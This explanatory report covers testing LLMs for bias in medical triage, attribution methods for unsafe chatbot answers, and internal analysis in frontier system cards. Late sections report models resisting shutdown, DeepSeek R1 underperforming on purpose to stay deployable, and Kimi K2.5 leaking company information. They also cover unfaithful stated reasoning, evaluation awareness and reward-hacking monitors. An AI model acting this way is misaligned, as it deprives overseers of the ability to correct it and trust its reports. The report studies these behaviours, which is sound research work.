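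| Background | Difference in the recommendations | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | More often no further testing; high-income patients more often got CT or MRI scans | A serious illness goes undetected |
| LGBTQIA+ | Mental-health assessment about six to seven times as often as for other groups | Staff put a physical illness down to mental health |
| Black or homeless | More urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment | Complications from a procedure the patient did not need |

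The ratio for mental-health assessment does not give the size of the hazard, so a safety case needs the absolute rates. A rise from 1% to 7% of patients and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but the second affects ten times as many people.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases, 32 labels and an unlabelled control, and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, so the symptoms had no influence on that recommendation. The rate for comparable groups with GPT-4o was 41 to 73%. Subtracting the rate for the unlabelled control would show how much of GPT-5's rate the label causes. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them, so these patients would be seen sooner but might still miss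 a scan they needed.

In a separate test, Omar and colleagues inserted one invented medical detail into each case. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The hazard is that a mistyped test result could become part of the advice. Adding one instruction to the prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%, and engineers can test this countermeasure in the same way.

### Typing errors, tone and gender in patients' messages

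*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) changed the way patients' messages were written. The study used GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all of which newer models have since replaced. The messages came from 61 computer-generated cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit health forum. These add up to 208, but the paper gives a total of 225 elsewhere.

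The researchers changed each message in nine ways. The smaller Llama model swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the message in an uncertain or expressive tone. Simple text rules added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case. Every model answered each version three times at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller Llama model then converted each reply into yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

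The table shows the results for the first question, averaged over the four models. The figures are percentage points above the variation between reruns. For the last column, clinicians' answers determined which changes were errors.

| Change to the message | Answer changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
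| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

An expressive tone would therefore send about 59 more patients in every 1,000 home when they needed care. The hazard is under-triage of people who write emotionally, have trouble with a keyboard or are not fluent in English. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this hazard. Gourabathina and colleagues report that it stayed about the same on these messages, because errors that withheld care increased while other errors decreased.

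When the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Gaps remained when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model predicted, so deleting "he" and "she" from a record would not remove this hazard.

The results for the question about visiting a clinician are harder to interpret. For seven of the nine edits, the excess shift towards less care is larger than the excess shift in both directions combined. Either the two rates have different denominators, or the edits shifted answers towards more care less often than plain reruns did. A developer would have to find out which before using these figures in a safety case.

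### Rewording as a second baseline

A comparison with reruns shows that an edit had an effect, but not that the patient's gender caused it, because any change in wording might change the answer in a borderline case. The table above suggests this, since swapping the gender changed 7.8% of the answers and typing errors, which are unrelated to gender, changed 7.0%.

*Compared to What?* (2026) tests the explanation directly on *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which has 800 versions of medical cases, with answers from four language models and 36 medical students. The original analysis found that the models were more sensitive to gender and tone than the human readers were. *Compared to What?* pairs each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text. Without this matching, an edit to 3% of a message would look harmless next to a paraphrase that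 changed 20%.

The effect of the edit exceeded the variation between reruns in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. It also exceeded the effect of paraphrasing in only 2 of those 14. *Compared to What?* could not distinguish the effect of swapping gender from that of paraphrasing, and found significant effects only for the expressive tone on the smaller model.

In the invented example, suppose that neutral rewordings of the same length moved 14 patients to less urgent care and 6 to more urgent care. That net shift of 4 percentage points would leave only 3 of the original 7 points for the sister's opinion. With 200 cases, the uncertainty on those 3 points is about 6 points either way, so the engineer could no longer claim that the sister's opinion has an effect of its own.

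The finding still matters for safety. An engineer checking that a patient's sex does not affect urgency should subtract the effect of rewording, but that effect itself violates a requirement that patients with the same symptoms receive the same advice however they describe their symptoms.

This baseline is needed even when the model's output involves no chance. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable word, so a rerun should give the same answer. It adds a block of patient context to the prompt and attributes any change in triage level to the added phrase. Even a slight influence on a borderline case can therefore count as an effect. A block containing a neutral phrase would show how much of the change comes from adding a block at all. *EQUITRIAGE* has a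 similar control for its gender swap, which also changes the patient's first name. In some copies, it changes only the name, for example from Keisha to Aaliyah, and keeps the gender and race the same.

### A consumer health chatbot in 2026

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service shortly after its release. They wrote 60 vignettes (short case descriptions) and varied four elements in every combination: the patient's race, sex, a barrier to care, and an anchoring remark that played down the symptoms. This gave 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses in total.

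Race, sex and access barriers had no significant effect, but the anchoring remark did. Its odds ratio was 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. An odds ratio of that size would raise a 5% chance of less urgent advice to 38%. Replies to reviewers in the journal's *Peer Review File* add that borderline cases were more susceptible than clear ones. The hazard is that a relative's reassurance, repeated by the patient, delays treatment.

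The most widely reported result was that the service under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), but all 64 responses come from 16 versions of just four vignettes. These cover asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One reviewer pointed out that the edits mostly left the answers unchanged, so the 960 responses are not 960 separate tests. The service did well on additional textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis.

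In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one version of each of the 60 vignettes. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The table gives the share of answers within the range the original study accepted.

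| | Answer as a single letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Switching from a single-letter answer to free text lowered the score by 5.7 points with the patient-style wording but only about 1 point with the original wording. The original single-letter prompt also banned clarifying questions and required a confidence score, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of answer format. The effect of one change can therefore depend on the rest of the prompt, and a result from an exam-style prompt may not carry over to a chatbot that answers in paragraphs.

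How replies are classified into triage levels also affects the result. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% in free text. In every free-text error, the model advised same-day care, which counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Fraile Navarro and colleagues classified the replies with two language models, which disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages. *The Medium is the Message* used only one small model. Some of its shifts could come from replies that gave the same advice in different words, so a developer should have clinicians check a sample of the pairs of replies whose triage level changed.

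### Searching for the change that removes an unwanted output

In all these tests, the tester already suspects a particular detail of the prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), Goethals, Provost and Sedoc start instead from an unwanted property of the output and search for the parts of the prompt responsible for it. Their algorithm requires a classifier that detects the property in a reply, a score calculated over several replies, and a threshold that the score should fall below.

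In an invented triage example, a patient's message has four parts: chest pain for an hour, feeling anxious, a sister who says it's nothing, and no appointment available this week. The score is the number of replies out of 10 that advise waiting. It starts at 6, and the threshold is 3.

1. The algorithm masks each part in turn by replacing it with underscores, then generates 10 new replies. Without the sister's opinion the score is 4, without the appointment 4, without the anxiety 5 and without the chest pain 9.
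2. No single part brings the score below 3, so the algorithm tries pairs, starting with the parts that had the lowest scores.
3. Masking the sister's opinion and the appointment together brings the score to 2. This pair is an explanation.
4. The algorithm skips any larger set that contains this pair, because it would include parts that are not needed.

Each explanation is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough. As with counterfactual patients for the ventilator network, one prompt can have several explanations. The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

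Goethals and colleagues applied the algorithm to two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. None of their three case studies is medical.

In the first, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled the political leaning of each story. The explanations identified words that often led to right-leaning stories. With OLMo, 49.8% of stories from new headlines rich in these words leaned right, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the share to 31.4%. This is good evidence that the words affect the stories' leaning beyond the prompts the algorithm searched.

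The second study measured toxic text, which is rare, so it used 100 replies per prompt and a threshold of 5. New prompts built from words in the explanations led to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from any words in the most toxic prompts and 0.6% for the original dataset. Given the spread of the results, the gap between 3.0% and 2.3% is too small to show that the explanations helped.

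In the third, the algorithm masked whole sentences of long story prompts to find those that made the stories negative. Paraphrasing those sentences reduced the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the improvement came from rewording alone.

Chance can also produce false explanations. One prompt led OLMo to toxic output in 6 of 100 replies. If its true rate is 6%, a rerun with nothing masked would fall below the threshold of 5 toxic replies about 28% of the time. The reported masks reduced the count to 0 or 1, which is much less likely to happen by chance. But the prompt was selected for its high count, so its true rate may be lower than 6%. A safety engineer should confirm each explanation with new runs of both the original and the masked prompt.

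### Whether a model's stated reasons can replace the test

Asking the model for its reasons would take much less computation than running thousands of prompt pairs. Researchers test whether stated reasons are faithful by inserting a hint into the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often, and across 13 tasks the biased prompts reduced accuracy by up to 36%. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern in the examples.

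Those models did not have the long written reasoning of later ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

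If a triage model mentioned the sister's opinion at the 25% rate, a reviewer who read its explanations would identify only three or four of the 14 extra patients in the invented example. The other explanations might cite a normal temperature or the patient's young age, and the reviewer would have no reason to object to them.

Stated reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode, and found that the models' written reasoning almost always revealed that they had used the hints. A patient's income or a relative's remark needs no decoding, so it is the kind of influence a model is most likely to leave out, though this is an inference from tests on exam-style questions. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of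 Large Language Models*, still consider it unclear whether models' answers are faithful to the reasoning they provide.

Engineers can use the reasons a model gives to choose what to test. If a reply mentions the sister, they can remove her from the message and run the model again. If a reply does not mention her, that is not evidence that she had no influence on it.

### Edits that change too much and models that recognise a test

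An edit to a prompt may change clinical facts as well as style. "I have chest pain" and "I think I sort of have chest pain" give a doctor different information, so a model may reasonably answer them differently. Homelessness can also be clinically relevant, because a homeless patient can't follow advice to rest at home.

A blinded review can measure how often rewording changes a case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 vignettes in patients' words, and instructed it not to add or remove any facts. A physician who had not seen the results compared each rewrite with its original and judged that eight (13%) had altered the content or urgency. One added "I don't have labs" and four softened signs of urgency. That percentage is larger than most of the effects in the table on patients' messages. The researchers replaced all eight rewrites before they ran the test. A safety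 case should record a similar check, including who compared the pairs and how many they rejected. Another control is to show clinicians only one version of each case. If their answers differ between versions as often as the model's do, the edit has probably changed the case.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vignettes are easy to recognise because they give exact durations and numbered inhaler doses, and half of the 60 include measurements, such as laboratory results, that few patients would type into a chatbot. A label such as "low-income patient" at the top of an otherwise ordinary case also looks like a test for bias. Running each version in a new conversation prevents the model from comparing the two, but it may still recognise the test from a single version.

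Such recognition would most undermine a finding of no effect, like the one for race and sex in ChatGPT Health, because a model that treated patients equally only in tests it recognised would pass. It could also distort a positive result if the model overcorrected and rated marginalised patients as more urgent than it would in ordinary use. To make recognition less likely, engineers can work the detail into real patients' messages, with consent and identifying information removed, for instance by mentioning a night shift or a bus journey instead of stating an income. After release, they can compare the advice given to different groups of patients who later received the same diagnosis. This comparison is less controlled than a pair of prompts, but it tests the model in ordinary use.

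## Finding which part of a conversation led to an unsafe answer

In the triage experiments, testers chose a detail of the prompt and measured its effect. After an incident, an investigator instead starts with an unsafe answer and has to find what led to it in a conversation that may contain dozens of messages. Attribution methods can suggest which parts to examine, and the investigator can test the suggestion by editing those parts and replaying the conversation.

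In an invented conversation, a parent sends a health chatbot four messages. The parent first asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take for a headache, then tells the chatbot to keep to that dose in later answers to avoid confusion. In the third message, the parent asks whether to take the tablets with food, and in the fourth, how much a feverish four-year-old can have. The chatbot recommends the adult dose for the child.

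### Replacing a message and replaying the conversation

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, built a collection of 1,217 unsafe conversations and as many harmless ones, with almost nine user messages each. They replay the unsafe conversations with changes to identify which user text contributed to the unsafe answer. They first find the earliest clearly unsafe answer and select up to four user messages that may have contributed to it. They then replace one message, or one phrase within it, with neutral text such as a request to summarise the discussion so far. The model that gave the unsafe answer responds again while the other user messages stay fixed, and a second language model scores how unsafe the new answers are.

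A reduction in the unsafe score of at least 0.40 counts as strong evidence, and one between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak evidence. A change of less than 0.15 can serve as a negative example. For the ibuprofen conversation, the labels might look like this:

| Message replaced | Unsafe score | Reduction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | |
| Adult dose | 0.60 | 0.30 | Weak evidence |
| Keep to that dose | 0.20 | 0.70 | Strong evidence |
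| Tablets with food | 0.85 | 0.05 | Negative example |
| Dose for the child | 0.05 | 0.85 | Strong evidence |

The question about the child has the largest effect because without it the chatbot would not have recommended any dose for her, but the parent was right to ask it. A large reduction shows that the failure depended on a message. The investigator still has to decide how the chatbot should have handled that message.

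Replacing messages one at a time can also miss a cause. If the parent had asked twice for the same dose, replacing either request alone might not change the answer. The replays did not confirm any single phrase in 579 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations. Some of these conversations may not have been unsafe. When two people reviewed the test conversations, both confirmed the unsafe outcome for 84.2% of those with strong phrase evidence, but for only 41.9% of those without any.

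Subramanian and colleagues discard a replay if rerunning the unchanged conversation does not reproduce the stored answers exactly. This removes random variation, but an arbitrary edit might still make an answer safer. Their negative examples cannot show how often this happens, because the team kept only examples that had little effect.

### How MTAG-Probe ranks messages and phrases

Each replay requires new answers from the target model, so testing every phrase in a long conversation is slow. MTAG-Probe, a network with 397 million parameters, learns to predict the replay labels from the text of the conversation:

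1. An encoder turns each message, including the chatbot's, into one vector per token (a word or part of a word) and a summary vector for the whole message.
2. A second network combines the summaries, so that each message's vector also reflects the conversation around it.
3. Separate output layers score the whole conversation for safety, each user message as evidence, and each token in those messages as evidence.

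To test the rankings, Subramanian and colleagues deleted the 15% of user words with the highest scores from 182 unsafe test conversations and replayed them. They counted only conversations that still ended in an unsafe answer when replayed unchanged. One judge model found 99 such conversations and another found 51. By either judge, the deletion made 84.3% of the final answers safe.

Deleting the same number of random words made 49.5% of the unsafe answers safe by the first judge and 43.1% by the second. About half of the improvement therefore came from damaging the conversation in any way. An investigator who deletes a suspicious phrase and gets a safe answer has learned little until they try other deletions of the same length.

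The probe is also better at finding the right message than the right phrase. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted random stretches of text within the messages it selected, the probe's own classification changed from unsafe to safe in 44.0% of conversations, compared with 48.4% when they deleted the words it selected. When they deleted 20% of the words, the two figures were almost the same.

The two reviewers marked the essential messages before they saw the probe's choices. Both considered 117 conversations unsafe, and in 116 of these, at least some of the words the probe highlighted were in a message that each reviewer had marked. A simpler method, which masks each message in turn and measures how far the probe's unsafe score falls, identified such a message in 83.

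This simpler method is occlusion applied to text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the results depend on whether the tester masks words or replaces them. The choice made little difference in the MTAG-Probe experiments, where overwriting words with spaces changed the verdict in 50.0% of conversations and deleting them changed it in 48.4%.

Language models can also fill in missing information from what they learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that this limits how much an output changes when testers remove the sentences it seemed to depend on. In the ibuprofen conversation, the chatbot could still recommend the adult dose after an investigator deleted the message about it, because many texts in the chatbot's training data give that dose.

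Asking a language model to name the evidence was less reliable. When asked to identify the messages behind their own answers, the target models pointed to at least one message in 99.3% of conversations that contained no labelled evidence. The rate was 94.7% for the judge models and 28.7% for MTAG-Probe. On 587 harmless conversations with safety-related vocabulary, MTAG-Probe's rate rose to 42.2%. False alarms at that rate would be a serious problem for anyone using MTAG-Probe to search ordinary logs, but less so for an investigator who already has a confirmed failure.

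### Comparison with two gradient methods

Subramanian and colleagues also applied two gradient methods directly to the target models. Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the gradient for that number and adds the products. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline. The researchers used 32 steps and a baseline that sets every number in the user's token embeddings to zero. Both methods explained the probability that the target model assigned to its own first unsafe answer. The comparison covered the 146 adversarial test conversations that had such an answer stored.

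The table gives the results in percent. AUROC is the same measure as AUC in earlier sections, so random guessing scores 50. Average precision is higher when a method ranks evidence above other text.

| Measure | MTAG-Probe | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for phrases | 94.4 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| Average precision for phrases | 98.8 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Average precision for messages | 91.5 | 83.1 | 76.0 |
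| Top-ranked message is evidence | 83.5 | 71.6 | 49.5 |

The gradient methods ranked phrases little better than chance. Their average precision was 82.5% and 85.0%, while a random order would score about 82.4% because 82.4% of the scored characters are evidence. The methods did better at ranking whole messages.

Several features of text could explain the poor results. The first is that an embedding of zeros does not correspond to any word. Suppose a toy embedding has a single number, which is 1 for "adult" and −1 for "child", and the probability of the unsafe answer is 0.9 at 1 and 0.1 at −1. Replacing "adult" with "child" lowers the probability by 0.8. Integrated gradients instead compares "adult" with 0, an input that never appeared in training. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the probabilities at 1 and 0, so the score is 0.1 if the probability at 0 happens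 to be 0.8, but 0.7 if it happens to be 0.2.

The points on the straight line between the baseline and a word are not words, so *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the line with steps that stay close to real words. The standard path also changes every word in the sentence at the same time. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) instead moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It recommends the embedding of a mask token as the baseline, because some models learn during training to treat that token as a missing word.

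When a model is almost certain of its answer, gradients can be close to zero, as with the fire alarm above its cap. This affects gradient times input in particular. Integrated gradients needs enough steps to avoid the problem, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests it with 100 and 1,000 steps. An investigator can check whether 32 steps are enough by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the change in the model's output.

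The gradient methods also measured something different from what the replays measured. They explained the average log-probability of the words in the stored answer, while the labels depend on whether a new answer is unsafe. In the ibuprofen conversation, the unsafe answer might tell the parent to give the child 400 mg with food. The question about food makes the words "with food" more likely, so a gradient method could correctly give that question a high score. But the danger comes from the number 400, which is only one of many words in the average.

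These results do not rule out integrated gradients for language models in general. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models, found the method more reliable than the other gradient methods it tried. Integrated gradients might also have done better here with a different baseline, more steps and a score for the dangerous words alone.

### Whether the comparison favours the probe

MTAG-Probe had an advantage over the gradient methods because, unlike them, it trained on labels produced by the same replay procedure, target models and judges as the test labels. A high score therefore shows that the probe can predict the outcome of such replays on similar conversations. That ability is useful, but it does not show that the probe explains the target model's computation better than the gradient methods do.

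The phrase labels may also be easy to predict from the style of the text. Many of the candidates for evidence contain requests, while the negative controls come from background context, so a network could learn to tell requests from background. In support of this inference, a version of the probe that could not compare messages did slightly better on phrases than the full version (an F1 of 92.8% against 91.4%) but much worse on messages (50.6% against 61.9%). F1 combines precision and recall. Because 82.4% of characters count as evidence, marking every character as evidence would already give an F1 of about 90%.

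The probe would fail the randomisation test used for X-ray heatmaps, because it reads only the conversation and its scores do not depend on the target model's weights. It could keep identifying the same message as the cause after an update had fixed the fault. However, rewording the user messages without changing their meaning lowered the probe's F1 for messages from 61.9% to 46.9%.

A fairer test would delete the words that each method ranks highest, replay the target model, and count how many answers become safe. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains that this test must remove the same amount of information for every method, because otherwise the most destructive method could score best. Subramanian and colleagues followed this principle when they compared the probe with random deletion, but did not report a replay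 for the gradient methods.

### Editing prompts with ConceptX

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduced ConceptX, which needs no access to gradients. It scores only content words, which it calls concepts, and skips words such as "the" and "of". To compute each score, it creates many versions of the prompt with different concepts removed, then measures how similar the new answers are to the original. It can delete the concepts or replace them with neutral words or antonyms to keep the sentence grammatical.

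For example, a prompt might contain two concepts, "adult" and "fever". The answer's similarity to the original answer might be 1.0 with both words, 0.8 with only "adult", 0.5 with only "fever" and 0.4 with neither.

1. With "adult" in the prompt, the average similarity is (1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. Without it, the average is (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45. The score for "adult" is the difference, 0.45.
2. With "fever" in the prompt, the average is (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Without it, the average is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6, so "fever" scores 0.15.

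Amara and colleagues used the scores to edit 1,113 prompts designed to make Mistral-7B-Instruct give harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts whose answers another model judged unsafe.

| Remedy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.463 |
| Remove a random word | 0.383 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 0.328 |
| Replace ConceptX's top concept with an antonym | 0.308 |
| Remove ConceptX's top concept | 0.242 |
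| Remove the word GPT-4o mini considers responsible | 0.233 |
| Add a reminder to answer safely | 0.223 |

The best ConceptX result, a fall from 0.463 to 0.242, came from removing words both to calculate the scores and to edit the prompt. Replacing words worked less well, partly because many nouns have no antonym and were replaced with random words. Removing a random word achieved more than a third of the reduction. The small differences between the last three remedies could be due to chance.

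An answer can also become safe because the edited prompt no longer makes sense. Amara and colleagues suggest that removal works better because it disrupts the sentence's structure and meaning. A developer who wants to edit prompts automatically would therefore need to make the same edits to harmless prompts and count how many answers become useless. Adding the reminder worked at least as well as removal, without deleting anything the user wrote.

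ConceptX may be more useful for diagnosis. In a test with 240 instructions that ended by stating the user's gender, it ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases. TokenSHAP, a method that scores every token, did so in less than 10%. ConceptX had fewer words to rank, so a high rank was easier to reach. It can also overlook short words that reverse a meaning. If a parent wrote "not for an adult", ConceptX would score "adult" but skip "not".

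### A shutdown notice and the instructions around it

Attributing an answer to a phrase does not explain why the phrase had that effect. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) examines a test in which models kept working after a shutdown warning. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through they learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some observers had suspected that the models were trying to preserve themselves, but the instructions also conflicted, because a model that shut down could not finish its task.

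| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete the task | 7% |
| Complete the task, but allow a shutdown if notified | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Complete the task, with the shutdown request only afterwards | 100% |

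Even looking at a file before complying counted as a failure. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The clarified instructions also led OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to comply in all 500 runs of each model.

The experiment shows that the wording of the instructions controlled the behaviour in this test, but it gives less information about the cause. The clarified version changed both the priority of the shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so the result cannot separate their effects. If a model had a weak tendency to avoid shutdown that explicit instructions overrode, it would also have complied in all the clarified runs. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, but argues that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

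The remedy may also not carry over to other models or wordings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study of thirteen models. One of them, Grok 4, still resisted shutdown in 67% of runs after its instructions gave shutdown priority over the current task. Stronger wording reduced this to 2%. Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

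Gerson and Aditya describe a similar case in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. DeepSeek R1 did badly on an arithmetic test in about 60% of runs when a document stated that models with high scores would not be deployed. After the researchers clarified that they wanted the model to do its best, the rate fell to 4–7%. They attribute the original behaviour entirely to confusion about the user's intent. However, their edits also moved the warning about deployment to a less prominent place or marked it as meant for developers, so the model may have given the warning less weight.

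When several causes act together, changing one may not reveal the others. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson studied why Kimi K2.5 disclosed a company's surveillance work in an email to investors. Removing the ethical concerns from the company's files lowered the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%, and also removing several other factors lowered it to about 3%. Changing the country had no effect at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other factors were absent. The reasons the model gave most often were not the ones with the largest effect.

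UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* also notes that worrying behaviour is often compatible with a harmless explanation. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a model misread its instructions, clearer wording may be enough, but a model that pursues an aim of its own needs changes to its training or limits on what it can do.

### What an investigation report should contain

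An investigation report should let someone else repeat the replays and reach their own conclusion. It needs the complete input to the model, including the developer's instructions, the chatbot's earlier answers and any documents it retrieved. MTAG-Probe scores only user messages, so it cannot identify a faulty document as the cause. People should confirm that the answer was unsafe, given how far the two judge models disagreed. The report should also give the exact text of every edit so that readers can check what else the edit changed.

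For the ibuprofen conversation, the report could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Adult dose of ibuprofen recommended for a four-year-old, confirmed as unsafe by two pharmacists |
| Record | Full conversation, developer's instructions, retrieved documents, model version and settings |
| Reproduction | Unsafe answer in 40 of 50 reruns of the unchanged conversation |
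| Suspected causes | The request to keep to one dose, then the message about the adult dose, ranked by replacing whole messages |
| Test of the main suspect | Unsafe answer in 6 of 50 runs without the request, and in 39 of 50 with the request reworded |
| Control | Unsafe answer in 41 of 50 runs without the question about food |
| Combined test | Unsafe answer in 1 of 50 runs without the request and the message about the adult dose |
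| Remaining explanation | The chatbot may repeat any dose mentioned earlier, even if nobody asks it to |
| Remedy | An instruction to check the patient's age and weight before giving any dose |
| Test of the remedy | No unsafe dose in 300 new conversations about children, and 4 unnecessary refusals in 300 ordinary questions |
| Limits | This model version, in English, with ibuprofen only |

Developers should test the remaining explanation separately, for example with conversations that mention an adult dose but don't include a request to keep to it. They should also rerun the original conversation and the 600 new ones whenever they change the model or its instructions, since either change could bring the fault back.

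## Internal analysis in the release documents of frontier models

Someone investigating the ibuprofen conversation could edit the text and replay it. The company that built the chatbot could also read and change the numbers inside the model as it answered. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) now do this before some releases and publish part of what they find in a system card, a long report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports containing a general argument about risk, which later system cards update.

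Many of the internal analyses concern evaluation awareness, where a model treats its situation as a test. As in the triage tests, this can make good results weak evidence of safety. Developers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what influenced them. Internal analysis can reveal awareness that the written reasoning omits.

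### Reading one property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a formula that reads one property from an embedding:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the embedding, w gives each of its numbers a weight, and b sets the threshold. A positive score means that the probe detects the property. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers need embeddings from prompts that they know to be tests and from prompts that they know to be real use. In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers:

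| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Test A | (2, 1) |
| Test B | (2, 3) |
| Real use C | (0, 1) |
| Real use D | (0, 3) |

1. The average embedding is (2, 2) for the tests and (0, 2) for real use.
2. The averages differ only in the first number, so the weights are (1, 0).
3. The midpoint between the averages is 1, so b is −1 and the score is the first number minus 1.
4. A new prompt with the embedding (1.6, 2) scores 0.6, so the probe classifies it as a test.

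Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and with few examples a probe can separate the two groups by chance, so researchers have to check it on new prompts. A probe can also learn a shortcut. If every test prompt is tidy and every real one has typing errors, it may detect only the typing errors.

### Learned features

A probe finds only the property that researchers chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, known as features, without labels, and describes each embedding as a sum of a few of them. In the basic design, training minimises

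$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength, which is never negative. The first term penalises an inaccurate description of the embedding. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to 0.

Suppose the collection contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (3, 4) can be described exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second description, which uses a single feature.

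Someone then has to name the feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the *Claude Mythos Preview* system card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The features had names such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names are interpretations, and a feature that is strong in texts about guilt does not show that the model feels guilt.

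Anthropic also used such features to monitor training. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated process that sampled transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Unlike the distance monitor for driving images, this kind of monitor can show which concept it has detected, but it can miss a concept for which the autoencoder has learned no feature.

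### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the output. Suppose two models both produce the embedding (2, 3) for test B. Model P then calculates a cheating score as 5 minus the second number, while model Q subtracts both numbers from 5. Either model cheats if its score is above 1.

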